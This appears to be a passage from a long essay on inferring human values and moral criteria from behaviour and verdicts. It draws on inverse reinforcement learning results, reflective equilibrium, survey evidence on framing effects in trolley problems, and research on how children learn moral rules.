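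Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's behaviour has to say which parts are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they offered to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A policy already contains the offers people make, but a sensible account must add what they would have offered without the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann think this takes many extra choices, because people disagree about them. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to some gambling puzzles are rational. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract values from behaviour, without success.

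This is suggestive, but people may disagree about a question that has a short answer. The reversed account is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Two minus signs might add ten bits to the reversed account, which would favour the sensible account by about a thousand to one. But a language that recorded harms instead of benefits would put the minus signs in the sensible account. Since reasonable languages may differ by hundreds of bits, we can't use a ten-bit advantage to decide whether Nora loves her father.

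Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate accounts still count as simple when the measure includes running time as well as length. Limiting only the length of the reward function favours the indifferent account, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the length of the planner favours the greedy one. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a learner could meet that requirement by using the indifferent account for some of the person's choices and the greedy account for the rest.

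### From choices to moral verdicts

We can restate the result for case judgements by treating a verdict as a value that has passed through an error process. Let $C$ be a criterion, $E$ the process that turns it into what people actually say, and $V$ the full table of verdicts. The learner sees $V$ and wants to find $C$, knowing only that

$$V = E(C).$$

The learner can make any criterion fit by calling every verdict that conflicts with it a mistake. In the earlier counting argument, each verdict eliminated half the remaining criteria. But if any verdict might be a mistake, no verdict eliminates any criterion, and all of them remain even when the table is complete.

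The accounts of Nora have moral counterparts. On the indifferent account, nothing is right or wrong, but people issue verdicts anyway. On the greedy account, every verdict is correct. We can get a reversed account from the utilitarian view that we should maximise happiness and that people misjudge strange cases like Transplant. Its reverse is that we should maximise misery and that people misjudge nearly every case except those like Transplant, where they rightly refuse to save four lives on balance. Both views fit people's verdicts equally well.

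Part of the problem changes when we learn from verdicts instead of actions. The ambiguity about the park disappears if each verdict concerns one act, because there are no later rewards to cancel earlier ones. The greedy account also becomes less absurd. It is strange to think that Nora wants everything she does, but a philosopher could seriously hold that people's considered verdicts are all correct and that the criterion is as complicated as matching them requires.

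Verdicts also come in words. When people call cruelty wrong, we naturally take them to be trying to pick out wrong acts, which makes the contrary account hard to believe. That is a sensible assumption about speakers, but the learner has to bring it with her. (Kripke's sceptic would ask what fact about the speakers makes it true.)

A more serious difference is that a reward function represents what someone wants, and a judge, like the health official, may care about the wrong things. Someone who applies a racist principle carefully and consistently makes no error by his own values. To infer the moral criterion, the learner would need an error model that also covers mistaken values.

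### Unlimited data would not be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates the difficulty by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner's task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because a real learner has far less to work with, and he thinks it is still wide open.

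More data usually helps by improving a learner's predictions, but a perfect prediction of Nora's behaviour includes her silence at dinner. To get advice that is better than what she would do anyway, we need an error model that discards the silence and keeps the visit to her father. The model's predictive accuracy can't show whether it discards the right things. Christiano doubts that writing down all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also warns that the best answer to what the human brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", rather than the values we want to learn.

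He accepts that crude error models work in narrow domains where people act fairly rationally. Rawat and Rust describe one such success, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic and scenery, and improved the quality of the app's recommended routes by 16 to 24%. We can reasonably assume that drivers usually want to arrive and sometimes take a wrong turn, but it is much less clear what to assume about people who design a city or judge whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

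### When the error model is slightly wrong

A learner whose model of people's errors is roughly correct can still infer values that are not even roughly correct. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen. For example, the learner may be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, he may look as if he wanted a walk. Moral verdicts raise the same difficulty. A person who condemns the shove in Footbridge may doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. If so, she is judging a different case from the one the learner recorded.

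Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. A learner that assumes Alice is rational apart from random noise takes each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care about the task. In their simulation, this learner was very confident after six days that she didn't care. When Alice finally did the work, the learner attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared ended not much higher than it started. Another learner allowed that Alice might give extra weight to immediate unpleasantness, as procrastinators seem to, and never became confident that she didn't care.

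A wrong account of someone's values can also predict her behaviour very well. Suppose a woman does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner who thinks she enjoys boring work will be right on 99% of days. A learner who understands her goal but makes small errors about how she pursues it could easily do worse. The difference may show up only when a shortcut appears, because the first learner will expect her to carry on with the boring work.

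Even a model that predicts well in new situations may be wrong about values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. We may still think he is addicted and doesn't value smoking, but we base this on our experience of addiction and our sense of what matters to people.

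Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model on which people always choose the best option tolerates none. Under a common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is how good the option is for her in the long run and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better options. A learner using this model will still identify the best options if the person's mistakes follow a different pattern, as long as she chooses the best options more often than any others.

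For a verdict of "wrong" or "permissible", this means that people must get each case right more often than not. The learner can then follow the majority, even if some cases are much harder than others. But the condition applies to every case separately. If most people are wrong about Transplant, as utilitarians believe, then being right about almost every other case doesn't help the learner with Transplant.

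The later results are more worrying. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical behaviour under a wide class of error models, including Boltzmann rationality. This can happen when the person's preferences are weak. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values one option 0.004 more than another chooses it 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies would reverse the inferred preference.

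They also proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can produce an error of about half the maximum. Suppose the man in the park gains 4,500 on entering and loses 5,000 on leaving a step later, while the café is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain and loss cancel, so he has no reason to avoid the park. If the factor is really 0.91, the loss counts for 4,550, and he will avoid the park even if that means missing his coffee. A learner who assumed 0.9 would have to explain this some other way. Small mistakes about what his actions lead to can have equally large effects, but mistakes about $\beta$ do no harm.

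These are worst cases, and hardly anyone has feelings about parks like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid some of these results by considering only a restricted set of reward functions, but the set has to include the true one. The theorems show that a learner can't conclude that the values she infers are nearly right just because her error model is nearly right, though they don't show that inferences about values usually go badly wrong.

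### What people assume about each other

People do manage to infer what others want. Nora's friends would probably all say that she lost her nerve, and most of them would be surprised to hear that she hates her father. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that fits every conclusion, they must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough, and that the rest could be learned from data.

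If the learner assumes that people judge at least 95% of the types of case correctly, she can rule out the contrary account and the view that misery is what matters. With twenty features, about $2^{300{,}000}$ criteria still fit the complete table of verdicts, but a preference for short criteria is now more likely to work, because she can look for the shortest one that matches nearly all the verdicts. Whether she should trust the result depends on the few verdicts it dismisses. A short rule that permits the surgeon to operate might match 95% of verdicts, and she would still have to decide whether people are mistaken about Transplant or the case is an exception to the rule.

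People can share an assumption that is false. A programmer who corrects a system because it has drawn a silly conclusion about someone's values may also be adding her own assumptions without noticing.

Limited time and brainpower provide a more principled explanation for some mistakes. If a chess player loses her queen to a trap ten moves deep, we can tell she didn't want to lose it because she protects it against obvious threats. A learner could model people as doing their best with limited computation, and give more weight to verdicts on cases that are easy to think through. This could help with a case that affects hundreds of people in different ways, but it is less useful for Nora, who knew what she ought to say. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious version, in which many biases are efficient uses of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved. They think it would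 be extremely hard to apply, and that it wrongly treats what evolution selected for as our own goals.

Another approach is to measure brain activity. If we could see that the poker player was working out the odds from her cards, we'd conclude that she wanted the money. If she was studying her opponent's face, we might conclude that she wanted him to win. Brain data could also reveal desires that people never act on or mention. But we would have to know what each pattern of brain activity meant, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that this is itself a hard problem.

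Christiano is pessimistic about inferring values from behaviour with an error model, and prefers to define them through deliberation. We would ask what Nora would choose if she had plenty of time, good information and help thinking it through. The learner would then only have to predict what people would say after reflection. Steinhardt and Evans mention the same idea, which assumes that people's choices tend to fit their true values better when they put more effort into them. Steinhardt and Evans think turning this into a safe and practical method is still a challenging problem.

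This approach also needs a normative assumption, because someone has to decide what counts as good deliberation. Suppose Nora talks to an adviser for a week and then says that her friend deserved the mockery. The adviser may have helped her see something she had missed, or he may have manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their framework can represent both explanations, each as a planner paired with a reward function, and that the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

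## Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

If we define Nora's values as what she would choose after careful deliberation, we need to say what careful deliberation is. The best-known account in moral philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*. Someone starts with her judgements about cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and she stops when her principles and judgements all agree. She therefore works out a criterion and an error model together, because rejecting a judgement means counting it as a mistake.

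### From logic to ethics

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) trace reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies rules of inference. He answered that rules are justified by agreeing with the particular inferences people accept, and those inferences by following the rules. He thought this circularity was harmless because people can revise either the rules or the inferences. For example, someone may believe that whatever is true of each part of a thing is true of the whole. She gives up that rule when she notices that every brick in a wall weighs two kilograms but the wall weighs more. A gambler who expects tails after five heads usually gives up the inference instead, once he sees that it conflicts with the rule that separate tosses don't affect each other.

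John Rawls proposed a related procedure in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He began by defining the competent judges whose judgements it would use. A competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, listens to reasons on both sides, is aware of his own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls didn't require the judge to hold any particular moral theory, because that would have settled in advance which principles the procedure found.

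Even competent judges can be careless or biased, so Rawls used only their *considered judgements*. The judge must have looked into the case carefully, must feel certain, and must not stand to gain or suffer from his verdict. There must be evidence that other competent judges would agree. The verdict must also be intuitive, meaning that he didn't work it out from a principle. If a utilitarian condemned an act because his theory told him to, his verdict would fit utilitarianism whether or not the theory was true. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues for a similar reason that case judgements should come from public opinion, which is less tainted by commitment to principles than philosophers' opinions are.

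Rawls's conditions are an unusual error model in that they exclude verdicts because of the circumstances in which people reach them, regardless of what the verdicts are. They also exclude hypothetical cases, which would rule out nearly everything philosophers later said about trolley problems.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the method its present name and put more weight on revising judgements. He later stressed that people have "considered judgments at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*). A general judgement such as "slavery is unjust" can therefore be a starting point, as can a verdict on a particular act.

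Narrow equilibrium only requires someone's judgements to agree with a set of principles. Wide equilibrium also requires her to consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Norman Daniels added background theories, for example about what persons are or what role morality has in society. These could help her choose between principles that agree about every case. A duty-based theory and its consequentialist restatement may do so, but a theory of what gives people reasons to act might still favour one of them.

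### One round of adjustment

Ruth believes that people should always keep their promises. She also has views about four broken promises. The table shows these views alongside the verdicts of her principle and of two amended versions.

| What the promise-breaker does | Ruth's first judgement | Always keep promises | Exception for preventing serious harm | Further exception if the person promised will never notice |
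|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a friend's dinner because something better came up | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Skips the dinner to drive an injured stranger to hospital | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Doesn't repay $20 to a rich friend who has forgotten the loan | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Stops tending a dead aunt's roses because it is a chore | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

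Ruth's principle conflicts with two of her judgements. She is certain about the injured stranger, so she amends the principle to allow for preventing serious harm. The amended principle still implies that she acted wrongly over the loan. She could add a second exception for promises whose breach nobody will notice, but that would also allow her to neglect the roses, since her aunt won't notice, and she is sure that neglecting them is wrong.

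Ruth then reconsiders her judgement about the loan. She owes the $20, so she gains by being lenient, and Rawls's conditions would have excluded her judgement for that reason. She drops the judgement and pays her friend back. Her principle now has one exception and agrees with all her remaining judgements.

### How much to amend

Ruth could have kept both exceptions and added that the second doesn't apply to promises to the dead. Her principle would then have matched all four judgements. But if her leniency about the loan was a mistake, the longer principle would extend it to every debt that a lender forgets. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which happens when a rule fits the accidents of a sample so closely that it does worse on new cases. A principle can also be so short that it overrides correct judgements. "Everything is permissible", for example, overrides every judgement that an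 act is wrong.

One way to balance principles against judgements is to count bits, an approach statisticians call minimum description length. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 judgements over twenty features, and she records them by writing down a principle and then a list of the judgements that conflict with it. Identifying one of the 1,000 judgements takes about 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. An exception of the form "unless all of these features hold" takes about 32 bits, because there are $3^{20}$ possible exceptions. If one exception would cover three conflicting judgements, listing them takes only 30 bits, so she should treat them as mistakes. If it would also cover a fourth, listing them takes 40 bits, and amending the principle takes fewer.

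The method copes well with random slips because they seldom form a pattern that one clause can capture, but a prejudice does form a pattern. If Ruth's upbringing had given her the same bad reaction to fifty similar cases, following the method would lead her to write that reaction into her principle.

A philosopher who strongly prefers short principles will probably end up with one whether the moral criterion is short or long. The length of her principle is therefore poor evidence about the criterion's length, unless the principle also fits new judgements that she did not help select.

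### Fitting intuitions or explaining them away

Frances Kamm, who refined the doctrine of double effect to allow for Loop, is the best-known defender of close fitting. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) and elsewhere, she compares cases that differ in one small respect, takes her judgements about them as data, and revises her principle until it accounts for them. She then asks whether the principle reflects something that could matter morally, such as the respect owed to a person. This gives some protection against overfitting, because a clause added only to rescue one verdict would be hard to justify this way. But the protection is only as reliable as her sense of what could matter, and an ingenious philosopher can find a rationale for many clauses.

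Peter Singer thinks some of these data deserve no weight. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he drew on research by Joshua Greene and others, who scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. Dilemmas like Footbridge, which involve harming someone at close quarters, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than dilemmas like Switch did. Singer explains this by saying that our ancestors lived in small groups in which people could hurt each other only by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved a strong aversion to such acts but had no chance to evolve one to throwing switches. Whether a way of killing was available a million years ago makes no moral difference, so Singer concludes we shouldn't look for a principle that treats the two cases differently.

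Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument, because it discounts a judgement by tracing it to a cause unrelated to its truth. Greene compares moral intuitions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well for ordinary photographs and badly for unusual ones. Forty years before Singer, Timothy Sprigge raised a similar doubt about intuitions in strange cases without relying on brain scans.

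Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that brain scans add little to Singer's case for discounting the verdict on Footbridge. Singer has to assume that it doesn't matter morally whether a killer is close to his victim. That is a moral judgement, or a normative assumption in the terms used for Nora's choices, and someone who accepts it can dismiss the verdict without the scans. Singer also needs a reason not to discount his own starting points, since evolution may equally have given people the belief that five deaths are worse than one. He regards that belief as more rational than the aversion to pushing, but their origins can't establish this.

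The assumption isn't always controversial. If researchers found that jurors gave harsher sentences to defendants with darker skin, almost everyone would agree to discount those verdicts. The finding would matter a great deal, because the jurors might not have known what was influencing them. In the trolley cases, though, people disagree about whether the cause is irrelevant. Kamm can say that the shove is wrong because it uses a man's body as a means, and that closeness merely happens to come with it.

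### How stable the judgements are

Replacing the shove in Footbridge with a trapdoor helps to separate these explanations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one version of Footbridge, in which the victim is either shoved into the trolley's path or dropped into it through a trapdoor opened by a lever. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the shove averaged 5.3, the trapdoor 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Removing the physical contact therefore halved the gap between Footbridge and Switch. The remaining gap is what we'd expect if people also object to using someone as a means.

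The survey was mainly meant to test whether the order of the cases affected people's answers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had found that order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. In that study, 54% of philosophers gave Switch and the shove the same rating when they saw Switch first, compared with 73% when they saw the shove first.

The 2015 survey confirmed the pattern. Among all participants, the share who gave equal ratings to Switch and the shove rose from 24% to 45% when the shove came first. For Switch and the trapdoor, it rose from 46% to 70%. Most of the change was in Switch, which people judged more harshly when they had just condemned the shove. Its average rating went from 3.2 to 4.2, a change of 0.62 standard deviations, while the rating of the shove changed by only 0.18.

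Because the order was random, these figures imply that at least a fifth of participants would have answered differently about whether the shove and the switch were equally bad if they had seen the cases in the opposite order. The true share may be larger, since people who change in opposite directions cancel out. For similar reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't estimate the extent of such effects just by comparing groups, and should also question the same people more than once.

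Nothing that might have protected the philosophers seemed to help:

- Philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, showed effects at least as large as the others did. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26% to 56%. Among the remaining philosophers it went from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.
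- Half the participants had instructions to reflect and a compulsory 15-second delay. They took about twice as long, and the order affected them just as much.
- In a different problem, a disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the description (of this or a similar nuclear accident) referred to people who would "die", 79% of philosophers took the gamble. When it referred to people who would "be saved", 32% did. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

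An order effect isn't necessarily an error. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a 2024 paper on moral progress, cites evidence that people learn something from one trolley case and apply it to the next. Someone who saw Switch first had to rate it before she had thought about the shove. If thinking about the shove then taught her something about Switch, she would be following the method of reflective equilibrium by changing her mind. This explanation is hard to believe for the philosophers, since 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect.

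A question asked after both cases is a cleaner test, because by then everyone had seen both. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46% of those who saw the shove first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect on principles didn't recur. The choice of cases still had some influence, since non-philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect after the shove (60%) than after the trapdoor (50%), although the doctrine has nothing to do with physical contact.

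Other studies suggest that wording matters fairly often and that expertise helps only a little. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that describing the same outcome positively or negatively had a moderate effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested ethicists and laypeople for five possible biases. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five who would be saved than when it mentioned the fisherman who would be killed. Ethicists showed no significant effect. But the wording of a disease problem like the one above influenced both groups, and the overall difference between them wasn't significant.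 Wiegmann also acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for having tested several effects.

Some of the more alarming findings about moral judgement have held up less well. The philosopher Joshua Knobe titled a 2025 blog post *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Priming is the supposed influence of barely noticed cues, such as a clean smell in the room.

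A framing effect could affect an equilibrium even if it reverses nobody's verdict. *Reliable but not home free?* argues that framing changes the strength of people's intuitions, and that this is itself a problem for moral philosophy. Ruth kept her judgement about the stranger and dropped the one about the loan because she was surer of the first. A different description of the loan might have made her sure enough of that judgement to amend the principle instead.

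### A formal model

Critics have long complained that "going back and forth" is too vague to count as a method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can follow. An agent has a fixed stock of sentences and knows which imply which others. Some of the sentences are her current commitments $C$, and some make up her theory $T$. The model gives each combination a score,

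$$Z = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0),$$

where the three weights add up to 1. *Account*, $A$, measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. *Systematicity*, $S$, is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. *Faithfulness*, $F$, is lower when she has abandoned more of her initial commitments $C_0$.

She chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given her theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

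*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the model with trolley cases. An agent begins with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may turn the trolley in Switch, and nobody may push the man in Footbridge. Under one available principle, a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies two of her judgements and contradicts the one about Switch. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and concludes, as Thomson did in 2008, that the bystander may not turn the trolley. If faithfulness had nearly all the weight, she would keep all three judgements, even if her principle contradicted one of them. Critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are therefore objecting to a choice of weights,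 which informal descriptions of the method rarely specify.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments over seven sentences. The agent reached the best available score in 95% of them, and in 75% of those her theory implied exactly her commitments, so both happened in about 71% of runs. When they kept to four fixed sets of starting commitments and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%, or about 57% for both. Some agents miss the best score because they change only the theory or only the commitments at each step, when reaching a better combination would require changing both at once. Others reach the best score with a theory that doesn't exactly match their commitments, because the score also rewards systematicity and faithfulness.

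More than one position may also have the best score. In one of their examples, the agent starts with five commitments, and two incompatible principles each imply three of them. Whichever principle she adopts, she keeps the three commitments it implies, reverses one of the others and suspends judgement on the last. The two principles score equally, so the choice between them is random.

Systematicity in this model depends on how many principles a theory has and how much they imply. It doesn't measure description length, since a principle with a thousand clauses still counts as one. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving complicated principles out of the stock of sentences. That is reasonable for studying the method, but the modeller then decides beforehand which principles are simple enough to consider, so the simulations can't show whether reflective equilibrium would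 lead people to a short moral criterion.

### Different starting points

Since Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, critics have objected that two people could follow the method perfectly and end up with different principles. Freivogel tested this by generating 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and giving the model two random starting positions for each set. The process increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique result. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions, but not just any position.

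Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are less optimistic. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do, and each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. A rule consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. With five questions, there are only 128 such rules (ignoring those that accept or reject everything), compared with 4.3 billion possible criteria. When an agent's intuition conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either the limit or the model case.

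A moral version of one of their examples shows how two people who start with the same rule can come to disagree. The four questions are whether the act harmed someone, whether the agent meant it to, whether the victim objected, and whether the agent profited. Both people take an unpaid, deliberate assault (yes, yes, yes, no) as their model of a wrong act, and condemn any act that differs from it in at most one answer. They then hear about a hired thug whose blow missed but who got paid anyway (no, yes, yes, yes). Both feel that he acted wrongly, but their rule permits his act because it differs from the model in two answers. One person changes the model's first answer to "no", and the other changes its last answer to "yes". Either change makes the rule condemn the thug's act, but the two people now disagree about six of the sixteen types of case. The person who changed the first answer even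 permits a paid assault that succeeds, unless she has already condemned one or has an intuition about it that leads her to revise the rule again.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents and found that the agents tended to diverge. Giving them the same starting rule, the same intuitions or the same way of handling conflicts reduced the number of final positions, but all ten agreed only in very limited circumstances, most of them implausible in practice. Agreement was more likely, though not guaranteed, when the shared intuitions already followed a pattern.

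Some of this comes from how they built the model. Their agents cannot reopen a case they have decided, so an early choice can commit them permanently, whereas Ruth was free to change her mind about the loan. The agents also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium do so partly because their members influence one another.

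## How people learn moral rules from few examples

The simulated agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's study tended to end up with different rules, even when they started with the same one. Children seem to converge more reliably, since most grow up with much the same rules as the people around them even though no two see the same examples.

People learn moral rules with little explicit teaching. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations suggesting that parents rarely instruct young children about moral rules, and that when they do, they usually just say "no!" or "don't!". Parents hardly ever spell out which people or acts a rule doesn't cover. Even so, three-year-olds can pick up a new rule from a single episode.

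Most of a child's evidence about moral rules is less direct than being told "don't!". Children mostly watch adults make decisions and are rewarded or punished for their own behaviour, as Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). An adult who gives up her seat on a bus to an old person may be following a principle about old people, or she may be getting off at the next stop.

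The rules children learn from a few examples needn't match the moral criterion, but anyone who uses people's verdicts as evidence about that criterion needs to know where the rules behind those verdicts came from.

### A moral grammar

Noam Chomsky argued that children can learn their first language from patchy evidence because they are born with knowledge of what human grammars are like. Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail have proposed a similar theory for ethics, which Mikhail calls universal moral grammar. On this view, the mind has a specialised system that takes in a representation of an act, such as a bored boy pulling a girl's hair for fun, applies principles to it and produces a verdict (Kürthy, *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, 2019).

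Mikhail borrows many of these principles from law. They include prohibitions on homicide and on battery (touching someone without consent), along with a version of double effect. To apply them, the mind must turn a story into something like a diagram of the act, showing what caused what, which effects are bad, and which of them the agent intended. It then classifies the shove in Footbridge as a battery that the agent uses as a means, and the death in Switch as a side effect of saving five people. Mikhail uses this to explain why people who have never heard of double effect usually condemn the first act and permit the second. He also cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds use intention to distinguish between acts with the same result.

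The case for thinking that such principles are innate is an argument from *the poverty of the stimulus*:

1. Children come to judge new cases by rules that draw fine distinctions, such as the one between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it.
2. The examples and instructions they receive also fit rules that don't draw these distinctions.
3. A child with only general-purpose ways of learning would have no reliable way to get from that evidence to the rules that children actually acquire.
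4. Nearly all children acquire them anyway.

Children therefore start out with something specifically moral that narrows the rules they might infer. Harman made this point with the principle of double effect, which hardly anyone teaches children and ordinary examples don't seem to convey.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but underdetermination affects everything people learn from examples, so it shows only that children favour some rules over others before they see the examples. That preference could be innate but not specific to morality, or it could come from earlier learning.

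Critics can also question the first premise. Children need to understand intentions anyway to predict what people will do next. That understanding might make them react more strongly to deliberate harm, without any principle of double effect. Kürthy defends a related argument, that people must rely on abstract principles because they can judge an unlimited variety of acts. But a learner can also judge unfamiliar acts by comparing them with ones she remembers.

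Another difficulty is that moral rules vary between societies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention that some societies treat favouring relatives as corruption, while others think only a monster would hire a stranger instead of his own brother. Nativists can adapt Chomsky's explanation of why languages vary, and say that children inherit moral principles with some settings left open, which experience then fixes. This is a reasonable reply, but the more settings are left open, the more children have to learn.

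The third premise is the most vulnerable, because it depends on how much a general-purpose learner can do with a few examples.

### What the choice of examples reveals

Suppose a nursery has a rule about toys on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving a toy that someone else put there. During the week, the teacher scolds five children, all of whom had put a toy on the stairs. Both rules fit all five examples, so a learner who only eliminated rules that conflict with the evidence couldn't choose between them.

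Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), argue that she can do better by using the *size principle*, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. Suppose that half the ways of breaking the wider rule are failures to pick up a toy, and that the teacher's examples are drawn at random from the ways of breaking whichever rule is in force. The chance that all five examples would involve putting a toy on the stairs is $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5$, or 1 in 32, under the wider rule and 1 under the narrower rule, so the evidence favours the narrower rule by 32 to 1.

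More generally, let $|N|$ and $|W|$ be the numbers of possible violations of the narrower and the wider rule. If $n$ random examples fit both rules, they favour the narrower one by

$$\left(\frac{|W|}{|N|}\right)^n.$$

The learner multiplies this by the odds she started with. If she first thought the wider rule eight times as likely as the narrower one, she would favour the narrower one by 4 to 1 after five examples.

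Joshua May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates the size principle with dice. A friend picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting above 5. The six-sided die is 459 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce that sequence, but only about six times as likely as the seven-sided one. The principle is therefore better at ruling out rules that are far too wide than at distinguishing between rules of similar width.

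In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols extends the account to other distinctions. The harms people cause intentionally are a subset of the harms they foresee. If a child hears only about intentional harms, she has reason to infer a rule that covers only those. She could then learn something like the doctrine of double effect from ordinary scoldings, and Harman's example would no longer show that it must be innate.

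In the 2016 experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that participants who saw only acts that caused some outcome applied the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. They applied the rule to omissions only if the examples had included omissions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, add that participants inferred that the rule covered only acts from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome.

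If one rule covers half as many cases as another, a single example that fits both favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. A rule that also covers what people fail to prevent might cover far more than twice as many cases as a rule about acts alone, since at any moment each of us is failing to prevent a great many things. If it doesn't, the participants must already have expected rules to be about acts.

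The calculation also depends on how the examples are chosen. In Valiant's framework, cases are drawn independently of the rule, and a judge then gives a verdict on each. If the five cases had been drawn that way, both rules would have implied "wrong" for all five, so the odds would have stayed even, and more cases of the same kind would not have changed them.

What the teacher notices also matters. A child putting a toy on the stairs is easier to spot than a child walking past one. Suppose that even under the wider rule, nine out of ten scoldings would be for putting toys there. Each such scolding then favours the narrower rule by a factor of only $1/0.9$, or 1.11. Five favour it by 1.7 to 1, and it takes 33 to reach 32 to 1. A child who didn't allow for this would become far too confident that walking past a toy is fine. People could come to think that allowing harm is less serious than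 causing it partly because adults comment more on harms that someone visibly causes.

People seem to consider how a teacher chooses what to tell them. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned only what was forbidden inferred that everything else was permitted, while those who learned only what was permitted inferred that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned both a prohibition and a permission tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, though less so when an act might do harm.

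### Learning what rules are usually like

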